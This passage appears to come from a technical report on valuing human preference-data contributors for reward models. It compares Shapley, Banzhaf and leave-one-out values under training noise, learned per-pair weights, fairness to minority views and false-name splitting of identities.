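A person with hundreds of labels usually affects a model more than one image does, but the arithmetic is still discouraging. Suppose that a contributor truly raises accuracy by 0.05 points, and that scores from repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The developer trains m independent pairs of models, one with the contributor's labels and one without. Each difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3, or 0.42 points, and the average of m differences has a standard error of 0.42/√m. For the true effect to be two standard errors from zero,

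m = (2 × √2 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 288.

That is 576 training runs for one person. With 100 contributors, the developer can reuse the 288 runs on the full group but still needs 29,088 runs in total. Even then, the estimate for someone with this effect will be smaller than two standard errors half the time. Getting an estimate of at least two standard errors 80 per cent of the time takes about 580 pairs of runs per person.

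The same figures show why leave-one-out rankings can look random. If the true effects of the 100 contributors have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the expected correlation between rankings from two sets of single runs is roughly 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.3²), or 0.03.

Larger groups of contributors need far fewer pairs. If everyone in a group has the same effect and the effects add up, a group of g people needs 288/g² pairs.

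| People in the group | Joint effect (points) | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 288 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 72 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 1 |

Real groups will do worse than this if some members help and others harm, because their effects partly cancel. If the effects are as likely to be negative as positive, the typical joint effect grows only with the square root of g, and a group of ten needs about 29 pairs.

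### Why the Banzhaf value withstands noise

Wang and Jia explain the Banzhaf value's steadiness with a quantity they call the *safety margin*. Suppose player i adds at least τ more than player j, on average, to coalitions of each size. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the coalition scores that could reverse the ranking of i and j in the worst case. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 2ⁿ scores.

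The leave-one-out order of i and j depends on only two scores, v(N∖{i}) and v(N∖{j}), so noise that moves each by τ/2 in the wrong direction produces a tie. With nine players, the Banzhaf order depends equally on 256 scores, those of all the coalitions that contain exactly one of i and j. To produce a tie, noise has to move all 256 by τ/2 in the wrong direction, or some of them by much more. The Shapley order uses the same 256 scores but puts a quarter of the weight on four of them: i alone, j alone, everyone but i and everyone but j. Noise in one of those four scores therefore affects the order far more than the same amount of noise in the score of a middle-sized coalition.

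The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a fixed total weight, equal weights on the scores minimize the sum of the squared weights, which minimizes how much noise of a given size can change the values. A semivalue that weighted odd-sized and even-sized coalitions differently could match the Banzhaf value's margin, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use one.

The table gives the margins as multiples of the leave-one-out margin, calculated from their formulas.

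| Players | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 70 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the total noise also grows with the number of scores. In effect, the order is guaranteed to hold while the typical error in the relevant scores stays below half of τ, however many players there are. The guarantee also covers the worst possible noise, whereas training noise isn't chosen to reverse anyone's rank. If a developer with nine sources trained a model on each of the 511 possible groups, with independent noise of 0.3 points in each score, the standard deviation of a source's value would be 0.42 points for leave-one-out, 0.06 for Shapley and 0.03 for Banzhaf. Exact Shapley values may therefore be steady enough for a few large sources.

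The Banzhaf value is steadier than the Shapley value, but it gives up the efficiency axiom, which requires the contributors' values to sum to the total gain. Suppose ten contributors supply equivalent labels, and any one of them is enough to raise accuracy by 9 points. Their Shapley values are 0.9 each and sum to 9. The Banzhaf value credits each contributor only for joining the empty coalition, which is one of the 512 coalitions the other nine can form, so each gets 0.018 points and all ten together get 0.18. A developer can rescale Banzhaf values to fit a budget, but then each person's share depends on the errors in everyone else's value. Rescaling also breaks additivity, so separate shares for helpfulness and harmlessness no longer add up to the share for both.

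### Later tests of the Banzhaf claim

*Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) repeated the comparison on 20 classification datasets with ten seeds each. The Banzhaf value ranked training points more consistently than the Shapley value on all 20, with average rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.97, compared with 0.00 to 0.33 for Shapley.

A *weighted Banzhaf value* averages a player's marginal contributions over random coalitions that include each of the other players with probability w. Setting w to 0.5 gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, setting it to 1 gives leave-one-out, and setting it to 0 gives the player's effect when alone. The ordinary Banzhaf value was the most consistent of these values on only one of the 20 datasets, and the w that gave the most consistent values ranged from 0 to 0.85.

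This doesn't contradict Wang and Jia's theorem, which assumes nothing about the noise except its overall size. Li and Yu model the noise with one random factor per player, and the factor's variance depends on whether the player is in the coalition. If absent players contribute a variance of 1.5 and present ones 0.5, with no covariance, small coalitions have noisier scores. The best w is then 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75, which gives more weight to larger coalitions, whose scores are more reliable. In two games small enough to solve exactly, with ten training points each, the best w was about 0.53, very close to the 0.5 that gives the ordinary Banzhaf value.

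A consistent ranking can still be a poor one. Ranking contributors alphabetically, for example, would give the same order after every retraining. On the 2dplanes dataset, Li and Yu found that the Banzhaf value was far more consistent than the Shapley value (0.84 against 0.26) but worse at finding labels they had deliberately changed, with an F1 score of 0.35 against 0.41. Of their other 19 datasets, Banzhaf was better at finding the changed labels on 18 and tied on one.

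All of these players are single training points for classifiers. There is less evidence on preference data, and it concerns preference gaps rather than values. Tamine and colleagues repeated training runs with new seeds, but only to get a standard for judging their reconstruction method.

### Averaging over seeds

The direct remedy is to define v(S) as the expected score over all seeds and estimate it from repeated runs. This removes the instability from seeds, though as slowly as in the 288-run calculation, and it doesn't address the instability from a new pool or a new base model. The values also then describe models in general rather than the released model.

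Using smaller models might make the averaging practical. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influence small and large models in consistent ways. Its method averages scores over several trained models because changing only the seed can alter the results widely. Consistency across sizes would help a developer who moves to a larger version of the same model, but it wouldn't help A if the new model had already learned what A's labels teach.

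Averaging over training runs can also hide differences that matter. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who trains only once would probably notice only the first, but one who trains many models and keeps the best gains more from removing the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) likewise looks for examples that change the spread of outcomes over runs, whether or not they change the mean.

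Panda and colleagues propose measuring influence by how easily someone could tell from the outcome whether the data had been in the training set. Their score divides the effect by the ordinary variation between runs, so the invented contributor above would get 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. They estimate it from a single run by treating the training steps as repeated samples. On Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds, the scores varied 64 per cent less than those of LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. The score measures how reliably an effect appears, so a tiny but consistent benefit can outscore a large one that varies between runs.

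### Distributional Shapley values

Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, address the changing pool. They point out that a seller might value an example highly within the seller's own dataset, while a buyer with different data finds it worth much less. Their *distributional Shapley value* is the average Shapley value of an example z over all the datasets it might have joined:

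ν(z) = E[ φ(z; B ∪ {z}) ],

where B is a random set of m − 1 other examples from a population. They prove that this equals z's expected marginal contribution to a random set whose size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1. A developer can therefore estimate it by drawing random sets, without computing anyone else's value.

Under this definition, A's value no longer depends on which newcomers joined, because it is averaged over all those who could have. This removes the instability, but the value now measures what someone like A adds to a typical group of size m, rather than what A added to this group. It is therefore unsuitable for dividing the gain from a finished model, since the values add up to the total only on average.

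The value still depends on m and on the population. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that similar populations give similar values when the utility changes smoothly as one example replaces another, but the bound is loose for large groups. If replacing one example in a set of k changes the utility in proportion to 1/k, the bound on the shift between two populations hardly shrinks as m grows, while the differences between examples' values shrink roughly as log m / m. In a large pool, a small change in the population could therefore change the ranking even though the bound holds.

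To value people, the developer would also need a population of possible contributors to draw from, but usually has only the current workforce. Stable values would not always favour the contributor. In Ghorbani and colleagues' example of estimating an average, points far from the population mean have below-average values. A contributor with unusual tastes might likewise get a consistently low value.

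New contributors who add nothing useful can also lower existing contributors' Shapley values. In a nearest-neighbour example, *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise data cut the original points' total Shapley value by more than 25 per cent but left their Banzhaf values unchanged. This is probably because a distant, useless point still affects predictions in very small coalitions, where nothing closer is available, and the Shapley value gives those coalitions much more weight than the Banzhaf value does.

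### Values fixed to one run

A developer can instead hold the randomness constant. Watson and colleagues describe one way to do this, which trains each coalition's model in the same order as the released model and skips the examples that the coalition lacks. The utility then has no seed noise.

*MAGIC* (2025) shows that the effect of removing training data is much easier to predict when the randomness in training is fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom split the prediction error into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from the random seed, which no method can attribute to the data. The second part is zero when the starting weights and data order are fixed. Their method calculates each example's influence exactly by differentiating the final model's loss through every step of training. For Gemma-2B, a small language model, they removed random sets of 1 per cent of the instruction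 data and retrained with the same randomness. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

Like In-Run Data Shapley, the method measures what someone's labels did in this run rather than what they generally do, and that can depend on when the run used them. When Panda and colleagues swapped the positions of two training images of the same digit, one image's influence score was high when the model saw it early and much lower when the model saw it later. Recalculating a value tied to one run exactly reproduces the effect of that run's chance ordering.

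Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging a near-perfect single-run method over many seeds would give near-perfect estimates of how training data affect the model on average across runs. Even with many runs, this could save a lot of computation, because each run would produce estimates for everyone's labels at once.

### Larger groups

Valuing teams or firms instead of people reduces the instability, as the table of pairs shows, but it doesn't give a value for each person.

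In practice, grouping may improve stability only modestly. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) attributes the behaviour of models for tabular data to the synthetic tasks used to train them. Grouping the scores by the process that generated the tasks raised their stability across seeds and checkpoints from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions and from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn. The two methods could still differ on which tasks mattered most, so a group's value may be stable across seeds but still depend on the method used.

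### When pay or access depends on one run

If the developer trains one model with the labels of the contributor who truly adds 0.05 points and one without them, the measured effect will be negative 45 per cent of the time. Pay in proportion to that measurement would mostly reflect noise, and a negative result would be poor grounds for dismissal because it is almost as likely as a positive one.

The errors are correlated across people because leave-one-out values all use the same full-group score. If that one run scores 0.3 points too low, everyone's value falls by 0.3, and almost the whole workforce may appear harmful. This error would not change the ranking, but a rule that removes everyone with a value below zero could wrongly remove most of the workforce.

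A dishonest evaluator, of the kind Diehl and Wilson describe, could also search over seeds. Someone who trained twenty pairs and reported only the best could credit a contributor who has no effect with a gain of about 0.8 points. Any advance commitment therefore has to cover the seeds and the number of runs as well as the utility function.

Mistakes in pay can even out if the same person is valued on many jobs, but only slowly. In the invented case, the standard error after 100 jobs is still 0.04 points, nearly as large as the effect. A mistaken dismissal can't even out, because the contributor isn't measured again. The developer should therefore require much stronger evidence to cut off a contributor's access than to adjust a payment. The contributor's value should be below zero by more than its standard error over repeated runs, and should stay negative when the other contributors change.

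## Should contributors with higher values get more weight in training?

A developer can adjust how much a contributor's labels count, rather than only keep or drop them, by multiplying the loss on each preference pair by a weight. A pair with weight 2 counts as much as two identical pairs, and a pair with weight 0 doesn't count at all. The best weight for a contributor depends on whose labels are in the final training run. It need not be proportional to their Shapley value, which averages over many groups of contributors that will never exist.

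### Why a value is not a weight

In another invented example, contributors A and A′ supply identical labels, which raise accuracy by 10 points whether the developer uses one set or both. B labels different prompts and adds 4 points to any group. A adds 10 points in the half of the orders where it comes before A′, and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 5. A′ also has a value of 5, and B has a value of 4. A developer who can afford two contributors and picks the two with the highest values gets A and A′, who together add 10 points, while A and B would add 14.

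These values are reasonable as shares of the total gain, but they are misleading as a guide to selection, because A′ adds nothing once A is in the group and a single number per person can't express that. The Banzhaf values are also 5, 5 and 4. The leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 4. A developer who used these to pick the top two contributors would get B and one of the duplicates, but dropping everyone with a value of zero would remove both duplicates.

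Weighting contributors in proportion to their Shapley values can also make a model worse when there are no duplicates. Suppose a model's preference gap on some prompt is the weighted average of the gaps its contributors' labels imply. The right gap is 1, the base model's is 4, X's labels imply 1 and Y's imply 2. If utility is the fall in squared error, it is 9 with X alone, 8 with Y alone and 8.75 with both weighted equally. The Shapley values are then 4.88 for X and 3.88 for Y, so proportional weighting would give Y 44 per cent of the weight and produce a gap of 1.44, although the best weight for Y is zero. Y's value is high because Y would be a good substitute if X were absent, which is irrelevant when X is present.

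### When picking the highest values works

Ghorbani and Zou proposed choosing training data by Shapley value in 2019, but later tests gave mixed results on whether this beat choosing at random. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains why. It considers a developer who knows only the Shapley values and must judge which of two groups of data would train the better model. The developer has one worst-case chance of being right when the first group is at least as good, and another when the second is better. If the utility function can be anything, the two chances add up to at most 1, which the developer could also achieve by tossing a coin.

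This is because n values can't preserve all the information in 2ⁿ − 1 group scores. In the paper's example, a target set has equal numbers of three kinds of question. In one case, each of three data owners covers a different kind, so any two score 2/3. In another, owners 1 and 2 both cover the same two kinds and owner 3 covers the third, so owners 1 and 2 together score 2/3 but owners 1 and 3 score 1. Every owner's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. The theorem also holds for leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

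Real utility functions are not arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues prove that selection by value works in two situations. One is a mixture of good and bad data in which replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility. The highest values then pick out exactly the good examples, provided the developer keeps as many examples as there are good ones. The other is a utility of the form

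v(S) = f(w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the members of S),

where f never decreases. Here the highest values are the best choice for a group of any size. The sequential training that Tamine and colleagues used has this form on a single held-out pair, because the sources' effects on the gap add up. An average over many pairs generally doesn't have it.

The experiments, which treated each example in a classifier's training data as a player, match the theory. On clean data, selecting examples by Shapley value did about as well as random selection, sometimes worse, and far worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. After the researchers flipped many of the labels, selecting by Shapley value came close to the best random subset or beat it. Shapley values are therefore more reliable for removing bad labels than for choosing among good ones.

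Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, found a way to improve the choice among good data. Their method, NASH, computes each training example's value separately for every target example, which takes no extra training runs because accuracy is an average over target examples. It then adds examples one at a time to maximise

sum over target examples of [ 1 − exp(−λ × total value of the chosen data for that target example) ].

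The curve flattens as the total rises, so new data earn little credit for a target example that the chosen data already handle well. Suppose that in the duplicates case A and A′ teach the model to answer the same ten questions and B teaches it four others. A and A′ are each worth ½ on each of the ten, and B is worth 1 on each of the four. With λ = 2, A would raise the score by 6.3 and B by 3.5, so NASH picks A first. After that, A′ would add only 2.3, so NASH picks B, and the two together cover all 14 questions. With λ below about 0.8, the curve is too straight and NASH picks A′ instead of B.

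On classification tasks with models up to Llama-2-7B, NASH beat plain Shapley selection and random selection at every size tested, with both clean and noisy labels. Nobody has applied it to contributors of preference data. Doing so would require a value for each contributor on each target judgment, and those separate values would be noisier than each contributor's total value.

### Learning the weights directly

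Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, skip the values and search for the weights that make the trained model do best on a target set. They start with a weight of 1 on every preference pair, train a reward model, and update each weight by the rule

new w = max( 0, w − η × ∂(target loss)/∂w ).

The derivative measures how the finished model's target loss would change if the pair had counted slightly more during training. The researchers compute it by differentiating through the training steps, using the technique from Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC*. They give more weight to pairs that lower the target loss and less to pairs that raise it, then train again with the new weights and repeat.

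An influence function estimates roughly the same derivative, but only once, with all the weights at 1. Repeating the calculation allows each weight to be adjusted in light of the others. Once the model has learned what A and A′ both teach, extra weight on either has little effect, while extra weight on B still helps. Ideally, the process ends when no small change to any positive weight would lower the target loss. Contributors can have very different Shapley values at that point, even though giving any of them slightly more weight wouldn't lower the loss.

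Differentiating through a whole training run for every update takes a lot of computation. Driss and colleagues therefore usually divide the run into ten segments and update the weights after each one, using only each pair's effect within that segment. Shortening the segments to single training steps made the results much worse.

A separate weight for every pair is also useless for labels that arrive later. In a second version, a formula sets the weight from the text:

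w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b)),

where φ is a list of 4,608 numbers that a fixed language model produces from the prompt and the two responses. The researchers learn a and b, which is 4,609 numbers instead of one for each of 45,000 or more pairs. The formula always gives a positive weight: 0.05 when a · φ + b is −3, for example, and 2.13 when it is 2. It did about as well as separate weights.

Both versions also transferred to larger models. The researchers learned weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three did better with these weights than with equal weights. They still did better when the formula set weights for a pool about three times as large, most of which had not been used to learn the formula.

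### What the learned weights achieved

The main training set was 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a public site also known as LMArena. One target set, called STEM, held preferences on science, mathematics and coding that came from qualified annotators or from checks of the answer. With learned weights, the loss on separate STEM test pairs was 0.578. The best alternative, which scored the training pairs with an attribution method called TRAK and kept the top 90 per cent, reached 0.619. A model that gives every choice a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.693, so the task was hard for both methods. The model typically gave the recorded choice a probability of 56 per cent with learned weights, compared with 54 per cent with the TRAK method.

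When training used only the tenth of pairs that the alternatives scored highest, losses rose to between 1.0 and 1.8, far worse than guessing. In TracIn's top tenth, the shorter response was the preferred one in 81 per cent of pairs, compared with 40 per cent in the full pool. Driss and colleagues suggest that the reward model learned to judge by length. Each pair may have looked helpful by itself, even though training on them together made the model worse.

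In another test, the researchers mixed 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary votes. The bot votes raised the loss, especially when their share was large, and learned weights brought it back down in almost all of the mixtures. The weights on bot votes fell as learning went on. Weighting also made labels from a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, more useful. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones with equal weights made the reward model worse than using the human labels alone, but with learned weights the combination produced a better model than either source alone.

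Weights can be chosen for goals other than reducing the loss on preference pairs. Driss and colleagues also chose them so that the reward model's average scores would rank language models in the same order as Arena's human votes. A weighting formula learned on 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the rank correlation on held-out language models from 0.648 to 0.915. Giving each pair its own weight raised it to 0.925.

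These comparisons cover only scores that take less compute than Shapley values, such as influence. The method can also fit the target set too closely. With a target set of 3,000 expert-level votes, the first few updates improved the test loss and later ones made it worse, so the researchers used another 100 examples to decide when to stop.

Each pair has its own weight, and the formula doesn't take into account who labeled it. A developer could require all of one person's pairs to share a weight. By the chain rule, the derivative for that weight would be the sum of the derivatives for the person's pairs, so the calculation would need no new technique. Nobody seems to have tried this, and if someone labels coding questions well and medical questions badly, a shared weight would treat both kinds of labels the same.

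### Weights from a person's own record

Other methods do score people. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who occasionally choose between two responses. The developer can't repeat questions or check the answers, so Cai and Li generate the two responses with different language models, one stronger than the other. If careful users prefer the stronger model a fraction μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, prefers it with probability

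½ + η(μ − ½).

The method first estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then how attentive each user probably is. The developer must get μ from another source, such as a few dozen expert judgments, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a mostly careless user with μ = 1.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 choices, and used a reward model to make the careful ones. They kept the 80 per cent of users with the highest estimates and used DPO to train a language model on those users' labels. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the untrained one for three pairs of response-generating models.

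| Careful users prefer the stronger model | Half-attentive users prefer it | Win rate, all users | Win rate, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 74% | 58% | 64% |
| 74% | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 50% | 59% | 59% |

The method in effect gives each user a weight of 1 or 0. The best cut-off depended on how many users were careless, because a strict cut-off also discards good labels. A larger limitation is that the simulated users all had the same preferences. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive even if they chose carefully.

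Huang and colleagues weight pairs that several annotators have labelled. Their method trains on the preference it infers for each pair and gives the pair less weight when reliable annotators disagree. At a moderate setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair with a three-to-two split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. The two dissenting labels reduce the model's confidence but are never used as training labels.

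Annotators can be weighted by their consistency, without comparing them to anyone else. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying the loss on each annotator's labels by a score for how stable their answers are over time and when the wording or the order of the responses changes. An annotator who disagrees with the others but answers consistently would keep full weight. But consistent people can have systematically different standards from inconsistent ones, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with ratings of harm.

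### A weight is a share of the vote

When people disagree about what a model should do, their weights determine whose view prevails. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how. They prove that a model trained on pooled labels has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws a labeller at random for each prompt and follows that person's choice. Someone's chance of being drawn is their share of the training weight on that prompt. If contributor i gave nᵢ labels with weight wᵢ each, and everyone labels the same mix of prompts, the share is

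wᵢnᵢ / (sum of wⱼnⱼ over all contributors).

The proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses, that training and deployment have the same mix of prompts, and that the model's choices vary as the labels do. If a developer instead always delivers the higher-scoring response, the lottery becomes closer to a weighted majority vote, in which a united 30 per cent always loses to a united 70 per cent.

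The formula shows that "equal weights" can mean equal weight per label or equal influence per person. If every label has a weight of 1, a person with 2,000 labels has 40 times as much influence as a person with 50. To give them equal influence, the developer would have to give each of the second person's labels a weight of 40, which would also increase the influence of any mistakes in those labels.

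Changing the weights can help when some people care more than others. Suppose one person strongly prefers a response, with a gap of 4, and two others mildly prefer the alternative, with gaps of −1. Under Bradley–Terry, they choose the first response 98, 27 and 27 per cent of the time, so equal weights give it a 51 per cent chance. The average gap is 0.67, which corresponds to a 66 per cent chance. Reaching 66 per cent would require giving the first person 55 per cent of the weight on this prompt.

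Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that suitable weights can reproduce any such average of people's preferences, while equal weights can reproduce at most one. But the weights have to differ from prompt to prompt, so one Shapley value per person can't supply them. Calculating them also requires knowing how strongly each person feels, on a scale that allows comparisons between people.

### Who loses influence

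Weighting contributors by their agreement with a target set gives more influence to those who resemble the people in that set. Suppose 70 per cent of contributors hold one view on a contested subject, 30 per cent hold another, and the target set reflects the majority view. Across all prompts, contested or not, majority members agree with the target 90 per cent of the time and minority members 60 per cent. If weights are proportional to agreement, the minority's share of the vote falls from 30 to 22 per cent. If the developer removes contributors with negative values, that share may fall to zero.

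*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) shows how this can happen even in a method meant to represent minorities. When training a reward model for a cultural group, the method gives a preference less weight the more strongly a global reward model favours the response the group rejected, on the grounds that larger disagreements are more likely to be mistakes. That may be true of the average label, but the rule discounts the group most where its views are most distinctive. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the broader point that the method of combining labels determines which reasonable interpretations a model can still learn from.

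A developer could instead give more weight to the people whom the model serves worst. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare while letting nobody fall below a chosen floor, and prove that this is the same as adding weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this with the fitted preferences of 2,387 annotators of language model responses. Ordinary pooled training left some of them worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floors rose.

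They also describe the opposite rule, which limits how much everyone else may lose to accommodate one person and so reduces that person's relative weight. Weighting by Shapley value resembles this rule when the target set represents the other contributors. A dissenter could therefore get more weight under one reasonable rule and less under another, even with the same labels.

### The case for equal weights

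Unequal weights help only if the developer can estimate them well. Suppose half the contributors have twice the error variance of the other half. Ideal weights would reduce the variance of the pooled estimate by 11 per cent compared with equal weights. If each weight has a random error of about 35 per cent, that gain disappears. Estimates of individual contributions often have much larger errors because of noise between training runs.

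Wojtowicz and colleagues had the same problem when they measured how one person's participation changes another's welfare. They made two estimates from random halves of each person's comparisons. The correlation between the estimates was 0.90 for choices about kidney patients, where people had made about 480 comparisons each. It was 0.39 for language model responses and 0.08 for trolley problems, where people had made 50 to 70 each.

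Equal weights also leave less room for abuse, because an evaluator can't favour a friend by choosing a convenient utility function. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, if labels record only which response a person prefers and the weights don't depend on those reports, nobody gains by misreporting. Other schemes do adapt the weights, to reward honesty. Where annotators have what Coyne calls authority, as a representative panel on a political question might, an equal say helps make the result legitimate.

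Giving everyone in the pool equal weight is not neutral because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, a developer already sets the weights by deciding who gets to label. Equal weights also ignore how strongly people feel. In the worst case, following a weak majority preference can harm a minority far more than it benefits the majority, although the losses were limited in the four datasets the researchers examined. There is also no reason to give 10,000 bot votes the same weight as votes from people.

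The case for learned weights is therefore strongest for questions with checkable answers, such as the STEM pairs, and for votes that don't come from real people. On contested questions, equal shares per person are a better starting point, and anyone who departs from them should have to show a benefit. The developer can test for a benefit by training several times with each set of weights, comparing the models on judgments not used to choose the weights, and reporting results separately for the people whose share went down.

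## Can contributors raise their values by copying or splitting their data?

Equal shares per person work only if the developer knows how many people there are, because someone who opens a second account collects a second share. This is called a false-name split. It can also change Shapley values, even though they measure the effect of the labels rather than the number of accounts. Each identity that contributors present counts as a player in the formula, so a contributor who changes the list of players can change everyone's value without improving the model.

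### What a second name is worth

Suppose accuracy rises by 1 point only if the training data include both A's labels and B's. Whoever is added second gets credit for the full point, and each is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose A splits the same labels between two accounts, and the gain still requires all of them. The last of the three accounts to be added gets the credit, and each is last in a third of the orders. A's two accounts therefore have a combined value of 2/3, and B's value falls to 1/3.

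Contributors can raise their values by copying their data when their labels overlap with someone else's. Suppose A and B hold the same labels, and either set alone is enough to earn the full value of 1. Whoever arrives first gets the credit, and each is equally likely to be first, so each has a value of 1/2. If A submits a second copy under another name, A holds two of the three identities, and A's total value rises to 2/3.

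The wrong trick backfires, as A's total Shapley value shows:

| | One name | Labels split between two names | Copy added under a second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model needs both A and B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Either A or B is enough | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If the model needs labels from both A and B, copying A's labels makes them easier to replace than B's. If either contributor's labels are enough and A splits theirs in half, neither half receives credit unless both arrive before B's.

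A contributor therefore has to know something about how the labels combine, but can often make a reasonable guess, because training data tend to have diminishing returns. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that with diminishing returns, a player who adds one copy of their data under a second name never loses Shapley value, provided the copy adds nothing once the original is present. The copy gives the player's data another chance to come early in the order, when they add the most value.

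The earlier example with A, B and C, in which A's labels add most to small groups, shows the size of the effect.

| Names A uses for the same labels | Shapley total | Banzhaf total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.33 | 6.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 4.69 | 0 |

As A adds more copies, A's total Shapley value approaches 10, the value of A's labels on their own. Most of A's gain comes from B, whose value falls from 6.33 to 5.08 after the first copy. Under leave-one-out, copying reduces A's total to zero, because removing any one copy leaves an identical one in place.

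### An impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no payment rule can have both of these properties in every game:

1. Each reported identity receives exactly its Shapley value in the game among reported identities.
2. No contributor can increase their total payment by replacing one identity with several.

The proof uses only the example in which the model needs both A and B. By the first property, A receives 1/2 under one name and 1/3 under each of two names, for a total of 2/3. This total is larger than 1/2, which violates the second property. In this example, extra data never lower the utility, and the utility is always 0 or 1, so the conflict arises even if the theorem covers only such simple games.

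The gain can be much larger than a third. If the model needs all of n contributors, each receives 1/n. One of them splits into k names that are all needed, which makes n + k − 1 identities, and collects k/(n + k − 1). The total payment is therefore multiplied by

nk / (n + k − 1).

If one of two contributors uses two names, their payment rises by a factor of 4/3. With 100 contributors, the factor is 1.98, because a second name hardly reduces the value of the first. Using three names in the larger group would nearly triple the payment.

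A cost per account limits how many names a contributor will use. With two contributors, A's second name adds 1/6 of the total gain to A's share, the third adds 1/12 and the fourth 1/20. If opening an account costs a tenth of the total gain, A stops at two names.

The theorem rules out exact Shapley values for *reported identities*. It still allows rules that define the players differently, such as single labels or verified people, and it doesn't imply that every split raises a contributor's value.

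### Banzhaf values before and after rescaling

The raw Banzhaf value behaves differently because contributors' values don't have to add up to a fixed total. When the model needs both A and B and A uses k names, adding any one of those names changes the result for only one of the 2ᵏ coalitions of the other identities. A's total is therefore k/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 for one or two names, 3/8 for three and 1/4 for four. A gains nothing from a second name and loses value with each further one.

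Han and colleagues connect this to an axiom called 2-efficiency, under which merging two players leaves their combined Banzhaf value unchanged. Splitting data between two names therefore never changes the contributor's total, whatever the utility function, but splitting it among three can raise the total. Suppose A's labels are worth 1 point, any two thirds of them are worth the same, and one third alone is worth nothing. Under one name, A's Banzhaf value is 1. Under three names, each third adds 1 point to half of the possible coalitions of the other two, so each is worth 0.5 and A's total is 1.5.

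Rescaling Banzhaf values to fit a budget removes even the protection against a second name. In both of the two-contributor examples, the three identities have equal Banzhaf values after A's successful trick, so A, with two of the identities, gets 2/3 of the budget. Burnat and Davidson warn that raw and rescaled values can give opposite answers about whether splitting benefits a contributor. Developers have some protection if they use Banzhaf values only to rank contributors, but may have none if they divide a fixed sum in proportion to those values.

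### Adding up the values of single examples

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study contributors who own whole datasets. The usual method treats each dataset as one player, and they call splitting a dataset among several apparent owners a *shell company attack*. They identify a condition under which it pays on average. Let U(s) be the expected utility of s examples drawn from the same population. Splitting raises the owner's expected total if

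U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0.

Economists call this condition *prudence*. In learning curves with diminishing returns, it means that the gain from each further example shrinks by less and less. Suppose one, two and three batches of labels raise accuracy by 8, 12 and 14 points. The successive gains are 8, 4 and 2, and the formula gives 14 − 36 + 24 − 0 = 2. If A owns two batches and B owns one, A adds 12 points when arriving first and 6 when arriving second, so A's value is the average, 9. If A registers the two batches separately, three equal players get 4.67 points each, and A's total rises to 9.33. If the successive gains are instead 8, 6 and 4, the formula gives zero and splitting doesn't change A's total.

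Lee and colleagues add a *faithfulness* axiom, which requires a group's value to stay the same however the remaining data are grouped. The only rule that satisfies this axiom and group versions of the usual Shapley axioms is to add up the Shapley values of the group's individual examples.

If every example forms its own group, the other axioms give each example its ordinary Shapley value. If we then combine A's examples into one group and leave the rest separate, the others keep their values by faithfulness. By efficiency, A must receive the rest of the total, which is the sum of the values of A's own examples. By faithfulness again, A receives the same amount however the other examples are grouped.

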